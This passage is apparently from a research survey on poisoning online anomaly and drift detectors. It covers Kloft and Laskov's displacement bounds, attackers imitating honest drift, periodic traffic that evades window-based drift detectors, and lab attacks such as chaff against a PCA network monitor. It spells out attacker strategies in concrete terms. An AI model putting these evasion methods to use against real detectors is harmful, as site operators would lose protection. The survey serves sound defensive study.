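The first factor is always below 1, so the expected displacement never exceeds ε/(1 − ε). This limit is about 0.05 radii when the share ε is 5%, 0.25 when it is 20% and 1 when it is 50%. The login page would then come to accept names of up to about 12.2, 13 and 16 characters, respectively. The 32-character name requires a displacement of five radii, which would take a share of five sixths, or about 83%.

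The condition for an attack to fail follows directly. Suppose the target lies d radii from the original center. The detector accepts it once the displacement reaches d − 1, so the attack fails on average if

d − 1 > ε/(1 − ε)

For instance, an attacker with a 20% share cannot expect to reach anything more than 1.25 radii from the original center. The 2012 article appears to print this inequality the wrong way round, which would mean that only attacks on nearby targets fail. The theorem and the article's figures for individual exploits both support the version given here. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a preprint of the same work, claimed only that an attacker with a small share fails "even with an infinite effort".

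The ratio ε/(1 − ε) is the number of hostile points per honest one. Kearns and Li's limit for classifiers, ε < δ/(1 + δ), uses the same ratio, since it is equivalent to requiring fewer than δ hostile examples per clean one. But their result covers every possible learner, while this one covers a single detector and an attacker who must stay inside its normal region.

The cap applies to the average outcome, but the center also varies randomly. With n = 1,000 and ε = 5%, Kloft and Laskov's variance formula allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the cap. An attacker who watches the center could wait until it happens to move in a favorable direction and send the hostile request then. With a window of 100,000, the random variation is ten times smaller.

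### Honest points that drop out

The cap relies on the detector accepting every honest point, even after its center has moved. But the move will put some honest points on the far side outside the accepted region. The detector then stops learning from those points, which would have pulled the center back hardest.

Dropouts can greatly increase how far an attacker moves the center. If honest values are spread evenly across the normal region, an attacker with a 20% share could move the center by 0.25 radii without dropouts. With dropouts, the center stops only after moving 1 radius, when the detector is rejecting half of all honest traffic. If the attacker's share is above 20%, the center never stops. Once the detector accepts no honest points, the center moves as fast as if the attacker were sending all the traffic.

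Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarm rate, the fraction of honest points that the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds a cap α, the system stops learning and returns to an earlier safe state. The rejected points can then be no more than a fraction α of the honest ones. This weakens the pull toward the original center by a factor of 1 − α at most, and it shifts the average of the accepted honest points toward the attacker by at most α. The new balance point is

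[ε + α(1 − ε)] / [(1 − ε)(1 − α)]

For ε = 5%, capping false alarms at 1% raises the limit on displacement from 0.053 to 0.063, and capping them at 0.5% raises it to 0.058. When α = 0, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

To cap the false alarm rate, the operator must know which alarms are false. Unlabeled data doesn't include this information, so somebody has to inspect a sample of rejected points or compare them with trusted reference data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, and only then training on it. Legitimate changes in the data also raise the rate, so the cap may stop training when the detector most needs updating.

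### Following honest change

Unlimited memory makes long attacks much harder, but some detectors use a window instead because data drifts. Kloft and Laskov (2010) point out in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* that remembering everything makes a detector less able to adjust when the data changes.

Suppose honest user names become two characters longer on average. A detector with a window of 1,000 that removes one point's worth of its average at each update absorbs 90% of the change after about 2,300 names. To absorb as much, a detector with unlimited memory needs nine times as many new names as it has already stored. If it has been running for a year, that would take nine more years at the same rate of traffic, and meanwhile it would raise too many alarms about long names and too few about short ones.

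The detector's update rule gives a point the same weight regardless of who sent it. If the window is short enough for the detector to adapt to an honest shift within a day, an attacker who dominates the traffic can also complete a poisoning attack within a day. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, which slows the attack and the adaptation to honest change by the same factor.

When the attacker's share is limited, however, memory affects only the speed of the attack. The balance between hostile and honest points doesn't depend on how much weight each new point carries, so the ceiling of ε/(1 − ε) also applies to the detector with unlimited memory. At a 5% share and n = 1,000, the center reaches 90% of the ceiling after about 2,400 arrivals with a window and about 10,300 without one. A long memory gives the operator more time to notice an attack, but lowering the ceiling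 requires reducing the attacker's share, for instance by limiting how many training examples can come from one source.

### What the bounds assume

Kloft and Laskov assume that the initial n points are clean. This matters because the acceptance test that limits each point's influence cannot be applied until the detector has a center, so an attacker who is already present in the initial data can place points anywhere.

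These bounds also assume a fixed radius, on the grounds that learning it from the data would give attackers another thing to poison. Many detectors, including Kruegel and Vigna's, learn from the data how far from normal an example may lie, so the bounds do not cover them.

The assumption least likely to hold on a real site is that the average of the honest data stays the same. If it moves toward the attacker's target, the honest data shifts the detector part of the way there. A sudden change is worse. Suppose the site begins to require e-mail addresses as user names, and nearly all honest names now exceed 12 characters. The detector rejects them, and it does not train on points it rejects. An attacker who was sending 2% of the traffic may now be sending almost all of the points that the detector accepts, and with a share near 100% there is hardly any limit on how far the attacker can move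 the detector. A cap on false alarms would catch this case, but it would also stop the detector from updating, leaving it outdated.

The attacker's share may also vary over time. Kloft and Laskov assume that each arrival has the same independent probability of being hostile, but traffic on most sites falls at night. If honest traffic drops to a tenth of its daytime level, a steady stream of hostile requests would rise from 2% of the total by day to about 17% at night. A window of only a few hours would then have a night-time ceiling of about 0.2 radii, ten times the daytime one. A window of several days would average this out.

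The analysis overestimates the attacker in one respect, by assuming that every point in the measurement space corresponds to a request someone could send. Kloft and Laskov accept this deliberately because underestimating an attacker would be more dangerous in a security analysis.

### A test on real web traffic

To see how far typical attacks lie from honest traffic, Kloft and Laskov spent ten days recording requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They collected 145,069 requests and used a random sample of 2,950. They also used 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can withstand known attacks. They adjusted the attacks to resemble the institute's ordinary requests so that only the harmful content would stand out.

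The detector counted how often each of the about 16.8 million possible sequences of three consecutive bytes occurred in a request. These counts, scaled so that the request's length did not matter, gave the request's position. Before any poisoning, the detector separated exploits from honest requests well, scoring 0.987 out of a possible 1 on a measure that considers only settings with fewer than 1% false alarms.

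An attacker who has calculated the best point still has to write a request that produces it. Most combinations of three-byte counts do not correspond to any possible text, and finding the closest match is computationally intractable in general. Kloft and Laskov avoided this problem by joining pieces of real requests in roughly the right proportions. The resulting request can be long, which might attract attention. To keep the server from reacting to the odd content, an attacker can put it in a part of the request that the server ignores.

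Kloft and Laskov's first experiment gave the attacker full control of the incoming data. The detector had 250 training points and a radius that produced 0.1% false alarms, and it used the rule that removes the nearest old point. All 20 exploits got through after the attacker had replaced 2% to 35% of the initial number of points, or about 5 to 88 requests. The center moved about half as fast as i/n, which they attribute to the approximations needed to build real requests.

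So few requests were enough because the exploits were already close to the normal region. In a further experiment with 1,000 training points, Kloft and Laskov measured how far outside the region each exploit lay. The distances ranged from 0.058 radii, for an attack on a program for administering mail servers, to 0.179 radii, for an attack on Microsoft's web server. At these distances unlimited memory barely helps, as the top rows of the table show. The exponential growth is reassuring only for attacks that would have to move much further than any of these 20.

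Using the formula for the ceiling, they then calculated the critical share of traffic that each exploit would require. These shares range from 5.5% to 15.2%, although the article's text rounds this to between 5% and 20%. They simulated the nearest and furthest exploits against a detector with a simple window, and the results agreed well with the formula. For the furthest, the formula predicted a critical share of 15.2%, and the simulated attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. For the nearest, it predicted 5.5%, and the attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. The critical shares for the other 18 exploits come from the formula alone.

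The theorem's guarantee is strong for a large site but weak for a small one, because the attacker needs between 0.058 and 0.179 hostile requests for every honest one. For a site with a million honest requests a day, that is 58,000 to 179,000 hostile requests daily for as long as the attack lasts, and Kloft and Laskov think the volume needed would be prohibitive on highly visible sites. For a site with a thousand honest requests a day, it is 58 to 179, which one person with a script could send.

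They also simulated attacks at different shares to see how many honest requests the detector would reject, and concluded that a cap of 0.5% on false alarms would not disrupt normal operation. That cap may be too loose to catch these attacks, though, because moving the center by 0.18 radii pushes few honest requests out of the region. It mainly protects against attackers who need to move the center further.

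The experiment simulated honest traffic by drawing from a fixed pool in random order. This removed the differences between day and night and between one day and the next, so the experiment confirms the formula only for traffic that does not drift. The data also comes from a single server and is more than a decade old. The measured distances of 0.058 to 0.179 depend on the server, the exploits and the choice of three-byte sequences, so an operator would need to measure them again for any other system.

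### Attackers who cannot see the future

The attacker's best point against Kloft and Laskov's detector depends only on where the center is now, so the attacker doesn't need to know what honest users will send next. That knowledge might matter more to an attacker who has to plan ahead. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied this case by treating poisoning as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the learner toward a target state while unpredictable data keeps arriving. Their attacker alters each example as it arrives instead of adding new ones. At every step, the attacker is penalized for the size of the alteration and for how far the learner still is from the target state. The attacker knows the learner's update rule and all past data, but neither the future data nor the distribution it comes from.

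The attack method uses past data to predict what is likely to arrive, plans a sequence of alterations, carries out only the next one, and then plans again. In one test, a clustering program tracked the centers of two groups of numbers. Honest data would have drawn the centers to −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Over 500 numbers, the attacker's total score, where lower is better, was 1,265 with this method, 1,256 for an attacker who knew the whole future stream, and 3,643 with no attack. A version that chose the alterations using reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error) scored 1,267.

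An attacker who minimized only the immediate cost at each step did poorly, with a cost of 3,372. Large early alterations add more cost at first, but they move the centers close to the target, where small corrections can hold them. Kloft and Laskov's attacker doesn't face this tradeoff, because it is penalized no more for a point at the edge than for a point anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues also tested ten real datasets, five of them for clustering. The planning attacker matched the all-knowing one on the seven datasets where it had enough computing time to plan 80 steps ahead.

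The clustering program in these tests accepted every altered number, so the results do not show how such an attacker would fare against an acceptance test. The honest data also kept the same distribution throughout, which made past data a good guide to future data. On a site where honest behavior drifts, the attacker would also have to forecast the drift.

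## Whether legitimate change can be told from deliberate contamination

Kloft and Laskov's cap on false alarms stops training whether an attacker has moved the detector's center or customers have changed their habits. The operator should restore the old center after an attack but let it move after a legitimate change.

### How a drift detector works

A drift detector is a program that monitors a stream of data and signals when the data has changed. Most drift detectors compare a recent window of examples with an older one and raise an alarm when a statistic measuring the difference passes a threshold. On the login page, the statistic could be the difference between the average length of the last 1,000 user names and that of the 1,000 before them. If the lengths of honest user names have a standard deviation of 1.5 characters, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.07 characters,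 so it will seldom push the difference past a threshold of 0.2.

A permutation test does the same job without assuming a bell curve. The program pools the two windows, splits the names at random into two new groups thousands of times, and calculates how often the new groups differ from each other at least as much as the real windows do. That fraction is the p-value, and a very small one signals drift.

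Other drift detectors track a classifier's error rate, which requires true labels for at least some of the data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes what usually happens around an alarm. At an early sign of change, the detector issues a warning and the system begins to store recent examples. If the change grows, the system replaces its model with one trained on the stored examples. An attacker who can set off the alarm may therefore also supply some of the replacement's training data.

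### Two histories behind one stream

An alarm shows that the data changed, but not who changed it. Suppose an attack and an honest change would each produce the same streams with the same probabilities. Any detection rule will then flag both equally often. A rule that catches 90% of these attacks also flags 90% of the honest changes, and a rule with a 1% false alarm rate catches only 1% of the attacks. A longer stream or a more sophisticated rule makes no difference. If the operator thought an honest explanation was 50 times likelier before looking at the data, it is still 50 times likelier afterwards. The same reasoning shows why a learner can fail in Huber's model, but here it also covers the order in which data arrives, and the attacker chooses when the hostile data arrives.

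Legitimate change and deliberate contamination usually produce slightly different data streams, so a test can do slightly better than chance at telling them apart. If no event's probability differs between the two by more than five percentage points, a test with a 1% false alarm rate catches at most 6% of attacks.

For example, Kloft and Laskov's detector has a center of 8 characters and a radius of 4 on the login page. An attacker who sends 20% of the traffic can move the center by ε/(1 − ε) = 0.25 radii, to 9 characters. The center would also move to 9 if customers' names became one character longer on average. An operator who stores only the center cannot tell which of these happened, but keeping the names often helps, because the attack described here leaves other traces.

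### What the attacker must imitate

Once the center has reached 9, the edge of the normal region is at 13 characters. The attacker sends names of exactly that length, which make up a fifth of all names. The other 80% come from honest customers and still average 8, so the overall average is 9, but the standard deviation has risen from 1.5 to about 2.4. If every customer's name had become one character longer, the average would also be 9, but the standard deviation would still be 1.5. A histogram would clearly show the difference between the two cases.

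The attacker cannot fully repair this by choosing different names. Let X be the old distribution of honest names and Q the changed distribution the attacker wants to imitate. The hostile names must then follow the distribution

N = (Q − (1 − ε)X)/ε

and N cannot be negative anywhere. So Q must keep at least a fraction 1 − ε of the old frequency at every length. When all names grow by one character, five-character names become about a fifth as common as before. An attacker with a 20% share can only dilute them, which leaves them 80% as common. Someone who can add data but not remove it cannot imitate customers who stop doing something.

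However, the attacker can imitate the arrival of a new group. Suppose a fifth of the site's traffic now comes from customers of a new partner company, whose user names average 13 characters. To imitate them, the attacker needs only to submit names that vary in length as real names do, at plausible hours and with plausible values in the other fields. The names must also not creep from 12 characters to 13 in step with the moving center. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that attackers study the deployed system and base their drift on its behavior, whereas most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the system. Honest customers do not know where the edge of the normal region is, so values that follow the edge are good evidence of an attack.

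An attacker who avoids that pattern can't move the center as far. If the hostile names lie on average three quarters of a radius from the center instead of a full radius, the maximum shift falls in proportion, from 0.25 radii to about 0.19.

Each additional field the operator records gives the attacker more to imitate, including how the fields vary together. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), which describes an attack on models that generate data, assumes that a defender will check the mean or frequency of each feature but not joint probabilities, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion possible combinations of values but only 435 pairs, which a defender could easily check. The assumption therefore seems too favorable to an attacker whose poison changes the relationship between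 two features.

### Changes that a drift detector misses

A drift detector may also fail to notice a change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, showed that with unlimited data, a detector that compares two windows misses a change if and only if the two windows in every pair it compares have the same average distribution. This holds for any statistic that is zero only when two distributions are equal, so whether the detector misses a change depends on which windows it compares, not on which of these statistics it uses.

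A detector that compares neighboring windows of equal length misses any pattern that repeats once per window. If each window is 24 hours long and an attacker sends the same traffic between three and four every morning, that traffic appears equally in both windows. A detector that compares recent data with a fixed reference from the start of the stream misses a repeating pattern if the pattern's average equals the reference's average, which can happen when the attacker was already active during the reference period. If the reference grows to include all past data, the detector misses only changes in the opening stretch of the stream, and only if all later data stays constant at that stretch's average. Detectors that update after whole chunks of data can miss any change that averages out within a chunk.

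Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, using a recent window of 100 and a permutation test with 2,500 random splits. They ran each setting 500 times and recorded the lowest p-value in each stream, which should be zero because every stream changed. On a repeating stream, the detector with neighboring windows had a lowest p-value between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of runs, far too high to raise an alarm. A fixed reference of 100 examples did no better, at 0.28 to 0.63, but a reference of 150 caught the change every time or almost every time. The results matched the theory in all cases but one.

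An operator can exploit that difference by running several detectors with different windows, because a change then has to escape all of them. Hinder and colleagues also report that this kind of attack fails against detectors that look for any change inside a single window.

Sampling noise, which the theorem ignores, gives a patient attacker another opening. If the attacker raises the average length by 0.05 characters per 1,000 names, neighboring windows will usually differ by less than the threshold of 0.2, yet after 20 windows the average will have risen by a full character. Comparing each window with a fixed reference would flag the rise after about four or five windows, but it would also flag an equally slow legitimate change.

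Operators sometimes want a drift detector to ignore certain changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water distribution network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. A detector with one-day windows flagged the weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. The one-week window works well for leaks because they don't follow a weekly schedule, but an attacker who knows the window length could evade the detector by poisoning the data on a matching schedule.

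### Drift detectors built to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk claim that existing drift detectors cannot separate real drift from adversarial drift, because they measure how far two distributions differ without examining what the new examples contain. An attacker can make a system adapt when nothing has changed, or inject contrary examples during a real change so that the system adapts slowly or not at all. Where people label only a few examples, poison that looks novel can also use up their time, even if they recognize it as poison.

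Their alternative is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the examples in the stream. A new trend in its reconstruction error signals drift. The network also limits the effect of poison by shrinking the influence of extreme examples on each training update and switching off inputs that a built-in model of noise identifies as corrupted.

The new drift detector was tested on 12 streams of one million to 9.6 million examples, six artificial and six from real sources such as network intrusion records. One attack gave 5% to 25% of the examples a wrong label at random. The other inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each, so the largest attack added 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the smallest stream and about 0.3% of the largest. Each drift detector triggered retraining of a standard classifier. The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks, ahead of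 five established ones, and stayed first when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. With inserted groups, the classifiers that relied on the established detectors eventually did worse than random guessing.

Korycki and Krawczyk's ranking of detectors is easier to interpret than their scores, because their main measure is defined one way and reported another. They define "Relative Loss of Robustness" as the fraction of performance lost to poisoning, so a high value should be bad, but their tables treat high values as good. With high values read as good, their detector scored 0.60 to 0.90 against inserted groups and its rivals scored 0.17 to 0.74.

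This does not refute the two-histories argument. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that poison makes up a small part of the stream and may come in bursts, while honest drift becomes increasingly common. This assumption about attackers may well be right, but the detector cannot check it. Their simulated attackers also did not adapt to the new detector. The detector reads labels as well as content, so it can look for the mismatch that a randomly flipped label creates. User names and web pages have no labels to compare with their content.

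### Letting people decide

*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) holds that an anomaly detector trained only on normal data cannot distinguish legitimate drift from a real anomaly, so people must label examples. Its system, OWAD, tries to keep the number of labels small. It converts the detector's raw scores to a common scale, such as the share of known normal examples that score lower. A permutation test then checks whether new scores differ from old ones. If they do, OWAD picks a few new examples that, together with old ones, reproduce the new distribution of scores. People inspect the chosen examples and discard the anomalies. OWAD then updates the detector while protecting the parts of the model that matter for old data that is still valid.

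Some of the legitimate changes in their data would alarm a security team. In records of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one user was authorized to log in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. The detector was meant to find intruders who move from machine to machine, and such an intruder might produce the same sudden spread of logins. The authorization records show that the change was legitimate, but the pattern of logins alone does not. In network traffic that Kyoto University collected, the share of one common type of connection rose from about 1% in 2006–2010 to more than 85% in 2014–2015.

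Another of their datasets contains a supercomputer's logs over 214 days. With labels for at most 30% of the new examples, OWAD reduced false alarms at the first check from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. An adapted version of Transcendent, a drift detector that other researchers built for malware classifiers, reduced false alarms to 1,508 but missed 552 anomalies, so adapting to new data can suppress true alarms as well as false ones.

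Han and colleagues also tried OWAD on three monitoring devices at a Chinese power grid company. False alarms per test week were:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no drift found |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

An operator who refused all updates for fear of poisoning would have gotten the results in the third and fourth columns. This is a strong practical reason to adapt the detector, and it explains why operators seldom follow advice to freeze it for long.

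These experiments measure recovery from change, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who shapes the change. Inspection helps if the hostile examples look hostile, but a reviewer who sees only a 12-character user name will correctly call it normal, even if an attacker chose it. The reviewer's time is also limited. For the Kyoto data, Han and colleagues recommend labeling about 5,000 connections a year, and an attacker who causes enough drift could make that number much too small.

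### What an attacker's limits are worth

The two-histories argument depends on an attacker who can imitate honest change perfectly. Real attackers have limited time, traffic and knowledge, and many will not try to imitate it that well. Even if a drift detector cannot determine who caused a change, it can still make a malicious change harder to carry out.

Detection can be nearly perfect when attackers do not try to imitate honest change. *USAD* (2026) compared two departures from a standard collection of small photographs. One was a newer collection of similar photographs, and the other was a set of photographs that an algorithm had altered very slightly to fool a classifier. With thresholds that gave 1% false alarms on the honest photographs, two statistics caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the altered batches. These attacks targeted an already trained classifier and did not poison its training,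 and the algorithm had no reason to make its alterations resemble the newer collection.

*USAD* suggests testing whether two distributions are close rather than equal, so that small honest shifts are acceptable. Any practical drift detector needs such an allowance, and an attacker can use it. Suppose the average length of honest user names wanders by up to 0.3 characters over a year. A threshold that ignores ordinary wandering lets an attacker shift the average by 0.3 characters, or 0.075 radii, without being flagged. That is more than the 0.058 radii that the nearest of Kloft and Laskov's exploits required. An attacker who needed five radii would gain little from the allowance.

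In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested how much a drift detector hinders an attacker with limited knowledge. Their defender trains a classifier on programs labeled harmful or harmless, then checks new programs from a later month. A drift detector ranks the new programs by how unfamiliar they are, and an analyst inspects the top 500, out of 6,212 in a Windows dataset and 4,103 in an Android dataset. To succeed, a malicious program must fool the classifier and stay out of the top 500.

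The attacker knows 10% of the training data and uses it to build stand-in models. The attacker then uses these models to design a trigger, a fixed change to a program's features that leaves its function intact, and adds it to harmless programs. The defender correctly labels these programs harmless and trains on them. For the Windows programs, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features.

With 100 poisoned programs in a training set of more than 22,000, the classifier alone missed 87% to 100% of the triggered malware, depending on the stand-in model. Poisoning contributed little to this, because an unpoisoned classifier missed 96% to 100% of malware with the same trigger.

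When the defender added a drift detector called CADE, more poison sometimes lowered the attacker's overall success. CADE uses a neural network that compresses each program into a short encoding from which it must be able to reconstruct the program. It measures unfamiliarity by the distance between a program's encoding and the center of each class. When many poisoned programs share a trigger, the network must give them distinct encodings to reconstruct them, so it moves them away from the crowded center of the harmless class. In one setting, the average distance of triggered malware from that center rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs went from 100 to 1,000. CADE therefore rated the malware as less familiar, and the analyst saw more of it.

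This protection seems to be a side effect of one design. With a larger network on the same Windows programs, the corresponding distance barely moved, from 0.63 to 0.59. Transcendent was much easier to evade when the defender built it directly on the malware classifier. An attacker who learns that 1,000 poisoned programs work less well than 100 will use 100. Still, such an attacker has to choose the trigger, the stand-in model and the number of poisoned programs more carefully, which Yang and colleagues present as the main lesson. The protection also depends heavily on the analyst, because the experiment assumes that inspection always reveals malware.

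### Information from outside the stream

An operator can settle the question with information that the attacker did not supply. The easiest to obtain is often the operator's own record of changes. If the site began accepting e-mail addresses on Monday and names grew longer on Tuesday, the new policy is probably the cause, since an attack would have had to begin at the same time by coincidence. Han and colleagues recommend checking for drift at suspicious moments, such as after a system update. However, an attacker who reads the site's announcements can time the attack to follow a change.

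Knowing where each request came from helps more. A fifth of the traffic coming from a handful of networks looks different from a fifth coming from customers everywhere. An attacker can rent machines in many places, but that costs money.

User identity lets the operator follow the same people over time. If established customers have not changed and all the long names come from new accounts, the operator can investigate those accounts. Identity can also reduce the attacker's share directly. Suppose 50 hostile accounts send 2,000 of a site's 10,000 daily requests, and 4,000 honest accounts send the rest. If the detector learns from one request per account per day, ε falls from 20% to about 1.2%, and the furthest the center can move falls from 0.25 radii to 0.0125. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts, so the strength of the defense depends on how hard it is to open one. The site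 must also be able to identify who sends each request, which a login page can do only after a successful login.

Trusted reference data must be collected after the change, but a few examples are enough to check for a large group. If a fifth of honest customers really do have long names now, 14 recently verified customers will include at least one with a long name about 96% of the time. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* calls guaranteed clean datasets unrealistic. That is probably fair for the huge collections used to train generative models, but the owner of a login page can verify 14 customers by phone.

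Outcomes that become known later, such as fraud reports or a confirmed break-in, can reveal changes that comparing windows of data would miss. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that drift can leave the observed distribution unchanged and still make a detector's decision boundary wrong. If thieves start logging in with stolen passwords as often as the real owners used to, the stream looks the same as before, and only the owners' complaints show what happened.

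Outcomes are much weaker evidence about poisoning itself. A 12-character user name does no damage, so nobody complains about it, and the first bad outcome may be the attack that the poisoning was meant to let through. A lack of good outcomes is more useful evidence, such as a large group of accounts that never buy anything. An operator can hold back new data until its outcomes are known and train only on requests that ended well. If those outcomes take two months to arrive, the detector will always be two months behind changes in honest customers' behavior.

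## Laboratory attacks on anomaly detectors and clustering

Kloft and Laskov's formulas cover a detector that learns only a center. Most detectors learn more, such as which measurements rise and fall together or which examples lie close to one another, and an attacker can try to distort any of it. Researchers have tested this in the laboratory, either by crafting training examples or by leaving recorded attacks in the training data. In their experiments, the attacker's share, ε, predicted the harm poorly.

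### A network monitor poisoned in one week

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector that watches a large network for sudden surges of traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. Traffic between two cities crosses several links, so the volumes on those links rise and fall together. On Abilene, a US research network, four directions captured most of the variation across 54 links. The detector treats variation along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of a measurement lies outside them.

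An attacker who wants to flood a victim with traffic along one route first sends varying amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along that route during the training week. Traffic volumes on those links then vary more, so the PCA-based detector learns that large swings there are normal, and the later flood fits the pattern. A filtering algorithm would treat the same excess variance as a sign of poisoning.

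Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one week of real Abilene traffic from 2004, then simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval of the next week. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. They then simulated an attacker who sees only the traffic on the link where the route begins and adds chaff when that link is already busy. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of the floods. At 20%, its performance was close to random guessing at any alarm threshold. When the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, the detector missed 38% of the floods with a 10% increase and more than 90% with a 30% increase, but Rubinstein and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic.

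The paper points out that an attacker with a 28% chance of success could try again. But each failure raises an alarm, and 28% is an average over routes and times, so some routes may be much harder to attack than others.

This attacker's strength is hard to express as ε because each training example is a snapshot of the whole network, in which chaff mixes with honest traffic. The attacker changes many snapshots slightly and controls none of them completely.

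### The same monitor poisoned slowly

The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out any traffic it flagged as anomalous. Rubinstein and colleagues also simulated an attacker who starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. When the chaff raised traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

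Leaving out the flagged traffic gave little protection. When traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff. At 15% a week, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the rate fell to about 5% because the accepted chaff had distorted the model.

The slow attack needs only slightly less chaff at its peak than the one-week attack. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% by the third week, while the one-week attack had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach the same 50%. Rubinstein and colleagues present the slow attack as needing much less chaff, but its main advantage seems to be that no single week contains an abrupt change. In this experiment, repeated retraining made the attack harder to notice, but a single round of training on live data was enough to do serious harm.

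The slow attack also ran on synthetic traffic with the same weekly pattern throughout. Rubinstein and colleagues chose this because the six months of real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week, even with no attacker. They say a learner in such conditions cannot tell harmless drift from poisoning, but the experiment doesn't test this because the synthetic traffic had no drift of its own.

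Their defense, Antidote, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their own median), so chaff has much less influence on the directions the detector learns. It also sets the alarm threshold with robust estimates. Antidote performed almost as well as the original detector on clean traffic and much better on poisoned traffic. It didn't need labels or trusted reference data, but it relies on the chaff being unusual compared with most of the week's traffic.

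### Attacks left in the training data

Training data can also be contaminated without crafted samples, for example if an intrusion is already under way when an operator starts collecting "normal" traffic. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) tested how contamination affects six neural-network detectors. They trained each one on normal network traffic mixed with randomly chosen attack records, at contamination levels of 0%, 5%, 8% and 12%, and averaged the results of 20 runs.

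Nkashama and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the fraction of alarms that are real attacks with the fraction of attacks that raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. On the most recent of their three datasets, the best detector fell from 0.675 with clean training data to 0.437 at 12% contamination, and another fell from 0.617 to 0.248. One detector barely changed, from 0.329 to 0.318, but it performed poorly even with clean data. On an older dataset called KDDCUP, all six detectors scored above 0.93 with clean data and between 0.407 and 0.925 at 12% contamination. KDDCUP is an odd test because attacks outnumber normal records in it by four to one. They swapped the labels so that the majority would count as normal, so the "contamination" was harmless traffic.

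The kind of attack mattered as much as the amount. For one detector, an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses an example and then tries to rebuild it), contamination of 5% with a random mixture of attacks lowered the F1 score from 0.63 to 0.53. Contamination of 1% did about as much damage when it consisted entirely of traffic from bots (machines an attacker controls remotely), and the autoencoder then failed to detect any bot traffic. With 1% from a flood attack by a single source, the score fell to 0.50. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, an evaluation of detectors for monitoring the health of machines, also suggests that the effect of contamination depends on the structure of the anomalies as well as their share.

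Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, ran a broader comparison on data from a water-treatment testbed. They trained 11 detectors on normal sensor and equipment readings and contaminated the data in three ways. They added randomly chosen attack records, added the attack records closest to the average normal record, or added a little random noise to existing normal records. The number of contaminated records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the original training set. (When the attacker adds records, 10% of the original set corresponds to ε ≈ 9.1%, because the set grows.)

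The table gives each detector's F1 score with clean training data and its largest loss across the 12 combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What its score measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence of 30 records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse a record's surroundings are compared with its neighbors' | 0.876 | 0.660 |
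| Angle-based detector | How much the angles to nearby records vary | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbors | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram detector | How rare each separate value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
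| Cluster-based detector | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits it takes to isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a center that ignores outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The four detectors that did best on clean data were among the five that lost most from poisoning. Adding randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the training set reduced the nearest-neighbor detector's score from 0.848 to 0.335 and the local outlier factor's from 0.876 to 0.398. The nearest-neighbor detector judges a record by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record, so once the training set contains five attack records, similar attacks look normal, no matter how many legitimate records it also contains. The scores of detectors that summarize the whole dataset, such as PCA and the histogram detector, changed much less.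 The isolation forest lost nothing, but it missed about 42% of attacks even with clean data.

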